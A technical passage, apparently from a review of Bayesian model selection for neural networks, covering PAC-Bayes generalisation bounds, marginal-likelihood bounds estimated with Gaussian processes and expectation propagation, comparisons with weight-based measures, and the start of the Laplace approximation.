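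The advantage disappears with enough training. Once many designs have training losses near zero, their summed losses are hard to tell apart, and validation accuracy becomes the better predictor. Ru and colleagues call validation accuracy the "gold standard" when full training is feasible. They trained all the designs in each comparison with the same settings, and Lyle warns against comparing designs trained with different settings. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay both change the training losses directly, and the relationship between training speed and generalisation then no longer holds.

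## Error bounds that depend on the marginal likelihood

The product form concerns predictions of the training labels. PAC-Bayes bounds connect the marginal likelihood to new data, and they hold even when the model is wrong and the prior is poor. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".)

Suppose we fix a network's weights before seeing any data, and the network then mislabels 2% of 50,000 training images. Its error rate on new images is probably close to 2%, because the training images are a random sample and had no influence on the weights. This reasoning fails once we train the network, because we then choose weights that do well on that sample. The more settings of the weights we could have chosen, the more likely one of them did well by luck.

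McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, starts from a list of candidate classifiers. Before the data arrive, someone gives each candidate f a prior probability P(f). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every candidate satisfies

error on new data ≤ training error + √( [log(1/P(f)) + log(1/δ)] / 2n )

With 50,000 images, δ = 5% and a thousand equally probable candidates, the last term is one percentage point.

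Network weights vary continuously, so any exact setting has prior probability zero and the last term is infinite. McAllester's way round this is to predict with a random network, drawing fresh weights for each prediction from some distribution Q. His 1999 bound, in the tidier form of the 2003 journal version, applies to any loss between 0 and 1:

average loss on new data ≤ average training loss + √( [KL(Q, prior) + log(n/δ) + 2] / (2n − 1) )

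Both averages are over weights drawn from Q. The training examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the new data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, the inequality holds for all Q at once, so we may choose Q after looking at the data.

The proof requires us to choose the prior before seeing the sample. For weights fixed in advance, a large gap between training loss and true loss is so improbable that exp((2n − 1) × gap²) averages at most 4n over possible samples. The same bound holds if we also average over the prior, but only because the prior does not depend on the sample. By Markov's inequality, the prior average is then below 4n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Replacing the average over the prior with an average over Q adds at most KL(Q, prior).

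Later versions are tighter. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) gives one, due to Catoni and Maurer, that measures the gap by relative entropy instead of subtraction. If Q has a training error of 2% on 50,000 images and a divergence of 500 nats from the prior, then with δ = 5% McAllester's form guarantees an error below 9.2% and the later one guarantees an error below 4.7%. For neural networks, though, even the best current bounds are much weaker than what testing on held-out data gives, according to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026).

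### The bound beside the fit-minus-penalty identity

Lotfi and colleagues point out that the identity from the first section, divided by −n, has nearly the same terms as McAllester's bound.

| | Negative log marginal likelihood, per label | McAllester's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Status | An exact value for the training data | A ceiling on loss on new data |
| Fit | Average log-loss on the training data | Average training loss, for any loss between 0 and 1 |
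| Penalty | KL / n | √( [KL + log(n/δ) + 2] / (2n − 1) ) |
| Distribution over weights | The Bayesian posterior | Any Q |

The square root changes how much the penalty counts relative to fit, so the bound can rank models differently from the marginal likelihood. Suppose two models have log-losses that always lie between 0 and 1, and each has 50,000 training labels. One has an average training loss of 0.02 and a divergence of 5,000 nats, while the other has 0.14 and 500 nats. The first model's log marginal likelihood is 1,500 nats higher, but the second has the smaller error bound, 0.21 against 0.24.

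McAllester also derived the Q that minimises his bound when there are finitely many candidates. It gives each candidate a probability proportional to its prior times exp(−β × training loss). The Bayesian posterior has the same form, with log-loss and β = n. In McAllester's bound, the best β depends on the divergence. For 50,000 examples and a divergence of 500 nats, it is only about 14,400, so the training data get less weight than under Bayes' rule. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the distribution minimising a PAC-Bayes bound is typically not the Bayesian posterior.

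### A bound containing the marginal likelihood itself

Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, found a case where the two coincide. They began with a bound by Olivier Catoni, again for losses between 0 and 1:

average loss on new data ≤ [ 1 − exp( −β × average training loss − (KL(Q, prior) + log(1/δ)) / n ) ] / (1 − e^(−β))

Here β is any positive constant fixed in advance. Suppose the log-loss always lies between a and b. Rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 and setting β = b − a leaves a bound that depends on Q only through

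n × average training log-loss + KL(Q, prior)

For the Bayesian posterior this sum is exactly −log p(D), by the fit-minus-penalty identity, and no other Q makes it smaller. Substituting it gives

average log-loss on new data ≤ a + (b − a)/(1 − e^(a−b)) × [ 1 − e^a (p(D) δ)^(1/n) ]

The left-hand side is an average over weights drawn from the posterior. The right-hand side falls as p(D) rises, so a higher marginal likelihood always gives a stronger guarantee.

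Take 50,000 images in ten classes and a model whose networks never give any label a probability below 1%. Then we can set a = 0 and b = log 100 = 4.61. With δ = 5%, the bound comes to:

| Log marginal likelihood | Per label | Ceiling on average log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| −5,000 | −0.10 | 0.44 |
| −15,000 | −0.30 | 1.21 |
| −50,000 | −1.00 | 2.94 |

Random guessing has a log-loss of 2.30, so the bound in the last row is useless. When a network ranks a wrong label first, it gives the correct label a probability of at most 50%, so its log-loss on that example is at least 0.69. Even the first row's bound of 0.44 therefore guarantees only that the error rate is below 64%.

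More data do not close the gap between this bound and the true loss. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and gives 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, and the prior is uniform over biases from 0.1 to 0.9. The log marginal likelihood is −503.6. A bias drawn from the posterior has an expected log-loss of 0.50 on the next toss, but the bound is 0.92, which is worse than the 0.69 from always predicting heads with probability 0.5. As the number of tosses goes to infinity, the bound falls only to 0.91.

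Germain and colleagues describe another bound that does converge to the true loss, in which the divergence is divided by √n instead of n. The Bayesian posterior no longer minimises this bound, so the marginal likelihood does not appear in it. *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (2019) also observes that the version closely linked to Bayesian inference does not converge.

### Losses with no upper limit

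A regression network can give an outlying data point an arbitrarily small density, so its log-loss has no ceiling b. One fix is to give zero prior probability to any weights that produce losses outside the range from a to b. Germain and colleagues preferred to assume that extreme losses are rare enough, which gives

average log-loss on new data ≤ −(1/n) log( p(D) δ ) + s² / (2(1 − c))

The constants s² and c describe how much the loss on one random data point varies around its expected value, and how heavy the tails of that loss are, when the weights are drawn from the prior. The bound is now linear in the log marginal likelihood, but its last term doesn't shrink as n grows.

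Their test was a linear regression with 20 inputs and a prior variance of 0.01 on each weight. There, s² was about 0.28 and c about 0.005, so the permanent gap was 0.14 nats per data point. Their bound was tighter than the bounds for limited losses at every sample size they tried, up to a million. But the values their formulas give for s² and c grow with the prior variance. A variance of 1 would raise the gap to about 10 nats per data point, and at a variance of 2 the theorem's conditions fail. The formula for s² also includes the size of the true weights and the true noise level, which are known only in simulations.

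### A random network or the model average

All these bounds apply to a network drawn at random from the posterior, which hardly anyone uses to make predictions. Most people use a single trained network, and Bayesians prefer to average predictions over the posterior.

Bernstein (2023), in *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons*, objects that bounds on an average over many networks do not show which individual network will generalise best. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) converts such a bound into one for the single network at the mean of Q, but this adds a penalty term.

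Any upper bound on the expected log-loss of random posterior samples also applies to the model average, because the log-loss of an averaged probability is never more than the average log-loss. After eight heads in ten tosses of the 0.8 coin, under the uniform prior, a sampled bias has an expected log-loss of 0.55 and the model average has 0.51. Lotfi and colleagues write that the guarantees are not concerned with the model average's performance, and the theorems do not target it directly, but they still bound its log-loss in this way. The bound is weaker for error rates, because in two-class problems a majority vote can make up to twice as many errors as a random sample, although it can also make none when the sample is wrong nearly half the time.

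The difference between picking one network at random and averaging the networks' predictions matters most when the networks make complementary mistakes. For example, a model might contain only two networks, with equal prior probabilities. On each photograph, a coin flip decides which network gives the correct label a probability of 90% and which gives it 10%. A network picked at random has an expected log-loss of 1.20, whatever the odds of picking each. An equal mixture always gives the correct label 50%, for a log-loss of 0.69. The bound does not reflect this gain, because changing the odds alters the divergence by at most 0.69 nats in total, spread over the whole training set. Lotfi and colleagues report the same pattern for PAC-Bayes bounds on real networks.

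The Bayesian posterior does not weight the two networks equally either. After 50,000 photographs the two log-likelihoods will typically differ by hundreds of nats by chance, so nearly all the posterior probability will be on one network. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, trace this to the quantity that the Bayesian posterior minimises, which contains the average score of individual weight settings rather than the score of their averaged predictions. They propose a posterior that minimises the score of the averaged predictions plus a divergence penalty. In the two-network example, this posterior would stay close to equal odds.

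McAllester listed a better guarantee for model averages as an open problem. Three recent papers make progress with bounds that do not contain the marginal likelihood p(D), so they offer no support for ranking networks by it. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, approximate the predictively oriented posterior with m sets of weights at a time. They show that the expected error of its model average exceeds that of the best possible mixture by a term of order log(n)/√n, under fairly mild conditions, plus one of order 1/m. Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, bounds the log-loss of a weighted average of finitely many models, assuming that their losses have thin tails. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) bounds a Bayesian network's average prediction using a measure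 of how well its class of functions can fit random noise.

### The cost of comparing many models

Each bound is for one prior and fails with probability at most δ. If we compare k models, the chance that at least one bound fails could be as high as kδ. To keep that chance at or below δ, we replace δ by δ/k in each bound, which has the same effect as adding log k to the divergence.

For a short list this adds almost nothing to the bound. A hundred architectures add 4.6 nats, or about 0.0001 nats per label with 50,000 labels. The addition is the same for every model on the list, so if the models share the constants a and b (or s² and c), the one with the highest marginal likelihood also has the lowest bound. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (2026) gives a guarantee of this type for a setting picked from a finite list by its evidence, and the error term includes the logarithm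 of the list's length. Germain and colleagues also note that averaging over the k models gives a bound at least as good as picking the best one, because the sum of their marginal likelihoods replaces the largest.

The same accounting cancels the advantage of MacKay's Sure Thing, a model that predicts the observed labels with certainty. There are 10^50,000 ways to label 50,000 images in ten classes, so choosing from a list with one Sure Thing for each labelling adds a penalty of about 115,000 nats, which equals the log loss of random guessing.

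Gradient-based tuning searches a continuum of priors, so k is infinite and this argument gives no guarantee. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that anyone who tunes this way loses any assurance that the resulting model will generalise. That seems too strong when there are only a few settings. A computer stores a setting in, say, 32 bits, so each setting has at most 2³² possible values and adds about 22 nats to log k. Tuning one prior precision for each of 100 layers would make log k about 2,200 nats, or 0.04 per label. Tuning a separate precision for each of a million weights would make it 22 million nats, which no marginal likelihood could offset, because a perfect score is only 115,000 nats better than random guessing. Their warning therefore holds for heavily tuned priors, which can overfit the training data.

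### Whether the theorem justifies model selection

Germain and colleagues present their result as an alternative explanation of the Bayesian preference for simple models that assumes only that the data are independent draws. As an illustration, they fitted polynomials to 15 noisy points from a sine curve, and the marginal likelihood was highest for the cubic. The training loss dropped sharply between degrees two and three and barely improved afterwards, while the divergence kept growing. Loss on 1,000 test points tended to rise beyond degree four.

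Other papers rely more heavily on the theorem. Ru and colleagues cite it to support their summed training loss, which they connect to the theorem through a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026) states that any approximation of the negative log marginal likelihood "directly controls an upper bound on the population risk". This is true only if the approximation does not overestimate p(D). If an estimate of log p(D) is 5,000 nats too high, the resulting "upper bound" can fall below the true loss. Ru and colleagues' lower bound is guaranteed to hold when the weights come from the exact posterior at each step, but not when they substitute weights from ordinary training.

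Lotfi and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it justifies choosing models by their marginal likelihood. Their main argument is that a loose bound doesn't indicate the actual error, so the model with the higher bound may still have the lower loss. Vague priors, for example, loosen the bound even when the posterior predicts well. They also note that researchers get tight bounds for deep networks by compressing them severely, which worsens their predictions, while enlarging a network usually improves its predictions and loosens its bound. Finally, the best bounds use a Q chosen to make the bound small, often a single Gaussian that isn't meant to approximate the Bayesian posterior, so the formula with p(D) does not apply to them.

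Lotfi and colleagues have the better argument about ranking models, but the theorem does support a weaker practice. Someone who fixes a short list of models in advance can rely on one whose marginal likelihood is high enough for a tight bound, without needing a test set or any belief in its prior. A low marginal likelihood, however, does not rule out good performance.

A better prior would tighten the bound, and it can be learned from the data. One valid way is to form the prior on part of the training data and compute the bound on the rest, which leads to the conditional marginal likelihood. *Relative Information Gain and Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) avoids splitting the data. Its ideal prior favours functions with low expected loss. Because the expected loss can't be computed, the proof replaces this prior with an approximation from the training sample. The bound accounts for the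 substitution and has a confidence term of 2 log(1/δ), compared with log(1/δ) for a fixed prior.

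## The probability that random weights fit the training labels

PAC-Bayes bounds become simpler for a classifier that makes no training errors. Suppose a network predicts one of two labels from the sign of a single output. We can then set the likelihood to 1 if the weights give every training label correctly and to 0 otherwise. The marginal likelihood is the average of this likelihood over the prior, which is the probability that a network with weights drawn at random from the prior labels the whole training set correctly.

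The posterior is the prior restricted to weights that classify every training example correctly. The fit term in the fit-minus-penalty identity is therefore zero, and the log marginal likelihood is minus the complexity penalty. For comparison, the log probability that 10,000 tosses of a fair coin match 10,000 given labels is −6,931.

### Random networks mostly compute simple functions

Many settings of the weights give the same function, so a prior over weights implies a prior over functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) measured this prior for a network small enough to study by counting. The network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. The inputs can take 128 combinations of values, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the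 network can express nearly all of them.

In a sample of ten billion random networks, some of these functions came up many times. If all the functions were equally probable, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The r-th most common function had a frequency close to 1/(88.7 r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions, so the formula has no adjustable constants. The most common function had a probability of about 1%. If the formula holds for every function, the rarest is more than 10³⁸ times less probable than the most common, but a sample of ten billion can check only about the first eight of these orders of magnitude.

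The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string of bits and measured how well a compression algorithm could shorten it. Every high-probability function compressed well. Probability also correlated with the length of the shortest logical expression for the function. They explain this with a result from algorithmic information theory, which says that if a simple procedure turns random inputs into outputs, the probability of an output x is at most

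2^(−a K(x) + b)

where K(x) approximates the length of the shortest description of x, and a and b depend on the procedure but not on x. The result does not prove that a procedure favours any outputs at all. It says that any outputs it does favour must be simple.

Counting is impossible for larger networks, so Valle Pérez and colleagues drew 250 random sets of weights for a four-layer convolutional network, recorded how the network labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with each set, and used the Gaussian process described below to estimate the probability of each labelling. The more probable labellings were again simpler, this time measured by how close the photographs lie to the boundary between the two labels.

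A preference for simple functions helps only if the true labelling is simple. The small network made more errors on inputs left out of training when the target function was more complex. We therefore cannot predict how well a network will generalise from the prior alone. The marginal likelihood could be a better predictor because it depends on both the prior and the labels.

### A ceiling on the error rate

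Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, give a bound for this case. Let P(S) be the marginal likelihood of n training examples, and draw one function from the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, and at least 1 − γ over the draw, its error rate ε on new data satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) < [ ln(1/P(S)) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ] / (n − 1)

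The theorem assumes two labels, independent training examples from the same source as the new data, and a prior chosen beforehand. It also assumes that the true labelling is one of the functions the model can express, which rules out noisy labels, such as different labels that people gave to identical photographs. The function must come from the exact posterior.

With 10,000 examples and a log marginal likelihood of −2,000, the first term alone gives a bound of 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18.1%. Setting δ and γ to 5% adds 15 nats and raises the bound to 18.3%.

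The number comes from how unlikely a bad function is to fit the training sample. A function with an error rate of 20% labels 10,000 random examples correctly with probability 0.8^10,000, or e^(−2,231). Functions at least this bad that fit the sample therefore have a total prior probability of at most e^(−2,231), on average over training samples. All the functions that fit have a total prior probability of e^(−2,000), so unless the sample is extraordinarily unlucky, the bad ones make up about e^(−231) of the posterior or less. The theorem includes the ln n term and the n − 1 because the 20% threshold has to depend on the sample.

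By the chain rule, P(S)^(1/n) is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct labels when it predicts each one given the labels before it. The ceiling is one minus this mean, apart from the small terms. In the example, the mean is 82%, and the probability of the first correct label is 50%.

The bound is therefore usually well above the final error, because it includes the early predictions. If the average error falls as n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, its mean over the learning curve is 1/(1 − α) times its final value. Valle-Pérez and Louis proved that the bound then falls at the same rate as the error and settles at a constant multiple of it, if the posterior never becomes almost certain of a wrong label. If the error probability also varies little enough between test points, the constant is exactly 1/(1 − α), so the bound is twice the error when the error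 falls as 1/√n. The log-loss bound of Germain and colleagues, by contrast, levelled off far above the true loss in the coin example.

Bernstein's objection to bounds on averages applies only in part here. The guarantee covers nearly every individual network drawn from the posterior, but it gives them all the same upper bound, so it cannot be used to choose the best one. Bernstein addresses that choice separately by proving that networks consistent with the training set converge on a single classifier as their width and normalised margin both go to infinity. This classifier approximates the networks' combined vote. The normalised margin is roughly how decisively a network separates the training labels.

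### Why functions give a smaller penalty than weights

Most PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks compare distributions over weights, one of which is typically a Gaussian around a single trained solution. The divergence between two distributions over weights is at least as large as the divergence between the distributions over functions that they imply, and it can be much larger.

Reordering the hidden units in a layer leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of 1,024 units has 1,024! orderings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 6,078. If the copies of a solution do not overlap, a distribution concentrated on one of them diverges from the prior by about 6,078 nats more than a distribution spread evenly over them all. The entire penalty in the example above was 2,000 nats. Valle-Pérez and Louis suggest that this kind of redundancy is one of the main reasons their bound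 is tighter than bounds based on weights.

### Replacing the network by a Gaussian process

Estimating a probability of e^(−2,000) by drawing random networks would take about 10⁸⁶⁹ draws. The Oxford group behind both studies instead uses the infinite-width limit, in which the network's outputs on the n training images are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Their covariance matrix, called the kernel, measures how strongly the outputs on each pair of images vary together across random networks.

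For fully connected ReLU networks, the kernel has an exact formula. For more complicated architectures, Valle-Pérez and Louis estimated it by sampling. They ran every image through M random networks and averaged the products of the last hidden layer's values for each pair of images. They set M to a tenth of the number of images, so 10,000 images required 1,000 networks and ten million forward passes. The sampling error shrinks as 1/√(Mn), where n is the width of the last hidden layer.

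The marginal likelihood is now the probability that all n entries of a Gaussian vector have the right sign. For two images, this probability has a closed form. If the outputs have a correlation of 0.9, both are positive with probability 0.43, and the first is positive and the second negative with probability 0.07. If the outputs were independent, each probability would be 0.25. An architecture therefore has a high marginal likelihood when its random networks produce correlated outputs for images that share a label.

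### Expectation propagation

With thousands of images the integral has no closed form, because each label cuts the Gaussian off sharply at zero. Expectation propagation replaces each cut-off with a scaled Gaussian curve, since a product of Gaussians is easy to integrate. The algorithm fits these curves one image at a time:

1. Remove the curve for one image from the current approximation. The rest gives a Gaussian distribution for the output on that image, based on the other labels.
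2. Apply the true cut-off to this distribution, and calculate the probability that remains, along with its mean and variance.
3. Choose a new curve for the image that reproduces those three numbers, put it back, and move to the next image.

If the output on an image has mean 1 and variance 1 before its own positive label is considered, removing the negative values leaves a probability of 0.84, a mean of 1.29 and a variance of 0.63. The algorithm sweeps through all the images until the curves stop changing, and the integral of the final product is the estimate of P(S). This estimate is exact for a single image, but for more than one it is an approximation with no guarantee about the size or direction of the error.

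The kernel for n training images has n² entries. At double precision it takes 0.8 gigabytes for 10,000 images and 80 gigabytes for 100,000. Computing time grows as n³, so ten times the data takes a thousand times as long. Valle-Pérez and Louis put the practical limit at about 100,000 examples, and they had to leave several architectures out of their larger experiments because of the computing resources required.

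The checks on accuracy are limited. Valle Pérez and colleagues took ten MNIST images, for which there are only 1,024 labellings, and drew ten million random networks with two hidden layers of 784 units. The labelling frequencies agreed very well with those from the Gaussian process. Expectation propagation also tracked these frequencies, although it appeared to overestimate the probabilities, which would make the bound too low. For 1,000 images, where counting is impossible, they compared expectation propagation with the Laplace approximation, which uses the curvature at the peak of the posterior. The two log-likelihoods differed by less than about 10%.

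Agreement between two approximations does not show that either is right. But a 10% error either way in a log marginal likelihood of −2,000 would only move the bound to between 16.5% and 19.8%. The same error would matter much more when comparing two architectures, because 200 nats is a factor of e²⁰⁰ in the marginal likelihood and could easily exceed the true difference between their log marginal likelihoods.

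### The bound beside measured errors

In their 2018 experiments, Valle Pérez and colleagues used 10,000 training images from each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They merged each dataset's ten classes into two groups of five.

| Network | | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Test error | 2.3% | 7.1% | 32.0% |
| | Bound | 13.4% | 17.5% | 48.5% |
| Fully connected | Test error | 3.1% | 7.0% | 34.1% |
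| | Bound | 16.9% | 18.8% | 51.8% |

The bound ranks the datasets correctly for both networks. The ratio of bound to error decreases from about six on MNIST to 1.5 on CIFAR-10, as the 1/(1 − α) formula predicts if errors fall more slowly on harder datasets.

The last entry is a problem for ranking models by marginal likelihood. A bound of 51.8% corresponds to a log marginal likelihood of about −7,280, roughly 350 nats lower than if each label were predicted by a coin toss. Yet the trained networks had an error rate of 34%, compared with 50% for coin tossing. If the estimate is about right, coin tossing has a marginal likelihood e³⁵⁰ times that of a model that generalises much better. A poorly chosen prior had the same effect in the earlier Gaussian examples.

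The bounds depend on the prior. The fully connected network in the table had a standard deviation of 10 for weights and biases, compared with 1 for the convolutional network, so the table compares two priors as well as two architectures. When Valle Pérez and colleagues used a variance of 1 for the fully connected network, its bound was higher for MNIST than for Fashion-MNIST, which is the wrong way round. They also measured the variance of the weights after ordinary training and found it about ten times smaller than in their prior. A prior with the measured variance gave bounds above 50% even when all the labels were correct.

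The test errors come from networks trained by gradient descent, whereas the theorem is about draws from the posterior. The 2018 paper assumes that training finds solutions with roughly their posterior probabilities, and checks this on the small network with seven inputs. The researchers trained it many times on samples of 118 of the 128 possible inputs and counted how often it learned each function. Plain stochastic gradient descent did not reach zero training error, so they used a popular variant called Adam and another variant that concentrates on the examples the network gets wrong. The frequencies were close to the Gaussian process probabilities, with some scatter. The agreement was significantly worse under a prior with smaller variances.

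### Nineteen architectures and seven criteria

Valle-Pérez and Louis later ran over 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures, from simple fully connected networks to large image classifiers such as ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. They used the same three datasets plus EMNIST and KMNIST, which contain handwritten characters, and again merged the classes into two groups. They judged the bound by seven criteria that they think any theory of generalisation should meet. It should respond correctly to changes in the data, the training-set size, the architecture and the optimiser, and it should be tight, take little computation and be rigorous.

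The bound was best at predicting how test error varies with the data. It rose with the test error as more of the training labels were randomised, and it ranked MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the right order. Once the training set was large enough, it usually identified the easier of the five datasets.

Both the error and the bound fell roughly as powers of the training set size n. The exponents depended mainly on the dataset, and those of the bound correlated well with those of the error, though their values differed. Valle-Pérez and Louis think the difference probably comes from expectation propagation, in which Mingard and colleagues had found systematic errors in 2020. The bound also reproduced a sudden drop in the error of a fully connected network on EMNIST between 4,000 and 15,000 images, but it did not match the error in such detail for other architectures.

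Results for architectures were encouraging but harder to interpret. On 1,000 KMNIST images, the error and the bound were both lowest for convolutional networks that average neighbouring values between layers (average pooling), higher for those that keep only the largest value (max pooling), and highest for those that do neither. On MNIST, the bound closely followed the error as the number of layers changed. Among modern architectures trained on 15,000 images, lower bounds tended to go with lower errors on all five datasets. But the differences in error between these networks were small, and the researchers could not tell whether departures from the trend came from the theory or from the approximations in the calculation.

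The bound does not depend on the choice of optimiser, because the calculation never uses one. Its values were informative and sometimes fairly close to the error. It takes more computation than most of the other bounds reviewed. The theorem is exact for Bayesian inference, but nobody has proved that it applies to ordinary training. Neither the infinite-width approximation nor expectation propagation comes with an error guarantee, so the computed values are only estimates of the bound.

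### Comparison with measures of the trained weights

Most rival measures of generalisation are based on the size of the trained network's weights or on how much small changes to them affect the loss. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025, revised 2026) tested how stable these measures are under changes to training details that barely affect the test error.

One example is the path norm, which combines the sizes of the weights along every path from input to output. For ResNet-50 trained on Fashion-MNIST with stochastic gradient descent and momentum, it started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and did not change consistently in one direction. Reducing Adam's learning rate tenfold raised the path norm to between 100,000 and a million and reversed the effect of random labels on it. The marginal-likelihood bound rose smoothly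 as the share of random labels grew.

A standard PAC-Bayes measure based on weights was steadier, but its values were nearly identical for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 at every training-set size. Its response to random labels depended on the training method. It rose from 3.6 to 4.7 under Adam at one learning rate, followed a shallow U around 8 at a lower rate, and stayed almost flat between 12 and 13 under stochastic gradient descent. The marginal-likelihood bound separated the three datasets and followed their learning curves. The comparison is inexact because Zhang and Louis computed the marginal-likelihood bound only on two-class versions of the datasets.

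In the very tight bounds that come from compressing a network, the divergence term hardly changed as the training set grew. Most of the value of these bounds came from training errors that the compressed network makes and the original network does not.

In another test, Zhang and Louis shuffled the pixels of the MNIST images. If every image is shuffled in the same way, the task is equivalent for a fully connected network, because its architecture doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 relies on neighbouring pixels and should do worse. Shuffling each image independently removes nearly all the useful information for both networks.

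| Network | Shuffling | Test error | Marginal-likelihood bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | None | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected | Same for all images | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected | Independent | 49–50% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 1.4–2.5% | 10.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Same for all images | 4.1–6.0% | 17.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Independent | 44–46% | 50.4% |

The ranges cover different optimisers and stopping rules. The bound correctly favours ResNet-50 when the images are not shuffled and the fully connected network when every image is shuffled in the same way. This is the clearest sign in these studies that the marginal likelihood can indicate whether an architecture suits a dataset. In the same experiments, the path norm of ResNet-50 varied from 0.016 to 3,375.

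Stability by itself is poor evidence that a measure predicts generalisation. Zhang and Louis point out that the number of weights in a network is perfectly stable under changes of optimiser but predicts generalisation poorly. Like the number of weights, the marginal-likelihood bound is stable because it does not depend on training. The main evidence for the bound is how it changes with the data. Ard Louis is an author of all three studies, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

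### What the infinite-width calculation leaves out

A finite network can learn features, meaning that its hidden layers change during training to represent the inputs in a way that suits the task. The Gaussian process cannot do this because its kernel is fixed before any labels are used. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that finite networks can outperform their infinite-width limits and that feature learning can determine how fast errors fall on some datasets. They recommend the bound as a reference point for testing other measures, but warn that its prior may be badly wrong for heavily augmented data or tasks that depend on feature learning.

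The width of a layer has no effect either, because the calculation treats every layer as infinitely wide. An engineer choosing between 256 and 1,024 units, or between two optimisers, gets the same answer for both options. The tests covered only two-class problems. Valle-Pérez and Louis expect the theorem to extend to more classes, but the Gaussian process calculation would be more complicated.

### Exact and approximate results for finite networks

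For regression with Gaussian noise, theorists can calculate the marginal likelihood of some finite networks. In 2023, Hanin and Zlokapa found an exact formula for deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights with no nonlinear function between them. These networks compute only linear functions, but their prior over those functions is not Gaussian unless the layers are infinitely wide.

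Hanin and Jiang (2026), in *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs*, extend this work to nonlinear networks. Their results depend on the ratio

τ = (number of layers × number of training examples) / width

The infinite-width limit is accurate when τ is close to zero. The earlier check of the Gaussian process used two hidden layers of 784 units and ten images, which gives a τ of 0.03. The fully connected networks in the 2020 study had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, so with 10,000 images τ is about 20. If the same ratio matters for ordinary classifiers, the agreement on ten images is little evidence that the limit is accurate in those experiments.

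For a deep linear network and noise-free data, Hanin and Jiang find that a small τ changes the log marginal likelihood of n examples by about

τ n (ν − 1)² / 4

where ν measures the size of the target values relative to what the prior expects, and equals 1 when they match. With 1,000 examples, τ = 0.2 and ν = 1.5, the gain is about 12 nats. The formula contains a square, so at this level of approximation extra depth never lowers the marginal likelihood. In effect, finite width multiplies all of a random network's outputs by a common random factor, and this factor varies more in deeper networks. A deeper network therefore gives more probability to targets that are unexpectedly large or small.

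In nonlinear networks, the nonlinearity also affects the marginal likelihood, and can lower it. Hanin and Jiang weaken the nonlinearity in each layer as the network gets deeper, because otherwise very deep random networks give degenerate outputs. To first order in τ, the change in the log marginal likelihood is the linear network's term plus a term from the infinite-width kernel. If the inputs are nearly orthogonal with a normalised length of 1, the targets are +1 or −1, and the nonlinearity is of the ReLU type, the linear term is zero. Depth then raises the marginal likelihood only if the square of the sum of the targets exceeds their number. With 1,000 targets, roughly 516 or more must have the same sign.

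In these cases the marginal likelihood favours depth for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, such as the overall scale of the targets or a slight imbalance between the labels. For noise-free data, the finite network's average prediction matches that of the infinite-width kernel to first order, and only the variance around it depends further on the training targets. Depth could therefore raise the marginal likelihood, and improve the test log-likelihood through better uncertainty estimates, without reducing the squared error.

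These results require squared loss and fewer training examples than input dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the theory does not cover a training set of 10,000 images. For finite networks on datasets of ordinary size, researchers have to approximate the marginal likelihood from the trained weights.

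## The Laplace estimate

The Laplace approximation, the oldest method for estimating the marginal likelihood of a trained network, replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the MAP solution. The integral of a Gaussian has an exact formula, so the estimate needs only the trained weights and the curvature of the posterior around them. MacKay used this method in his 1992 experiments, and much of the recent work on larger networks still uses it.

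### A Gaussian fitted to one peak

Let L(w) be the log-likelihood plus the log prior density:

L(w) = log p(D | w) + log p(w)

By Bayes' rule this is the log posterior plus the constant log p(D), so it peaks at the MAP solution, w*. The marginal likelihood is the integral of exp(L(w)) over all weights. Near the peak, a second-order expansion gives

L(w) ≈ L(w*) − ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

There is no first-order term because the gradient is zero at a peak. H is minus the Hessian of the log posterior, where the Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives. Those derivatives are negative at a peak, so the minus sign makes H positive, and H is then the precision matrix of the Gaussian. (Lotfi and colleagues print this definition without the minus sign, which would make the variances negative.) Integrating the Gaussian gives the estimate:

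log p(D) ≈ log p(D | w*) + log p(w*) + (P/2) log 2π − ½ log det H

Here P is the number of weights. The first term is the fit at the MAP solution and the second is the log prior density there. The last two terms sum to the log volume of the peak.

If every weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and precision λ, the constants cancel and the formula becomes easier to read:

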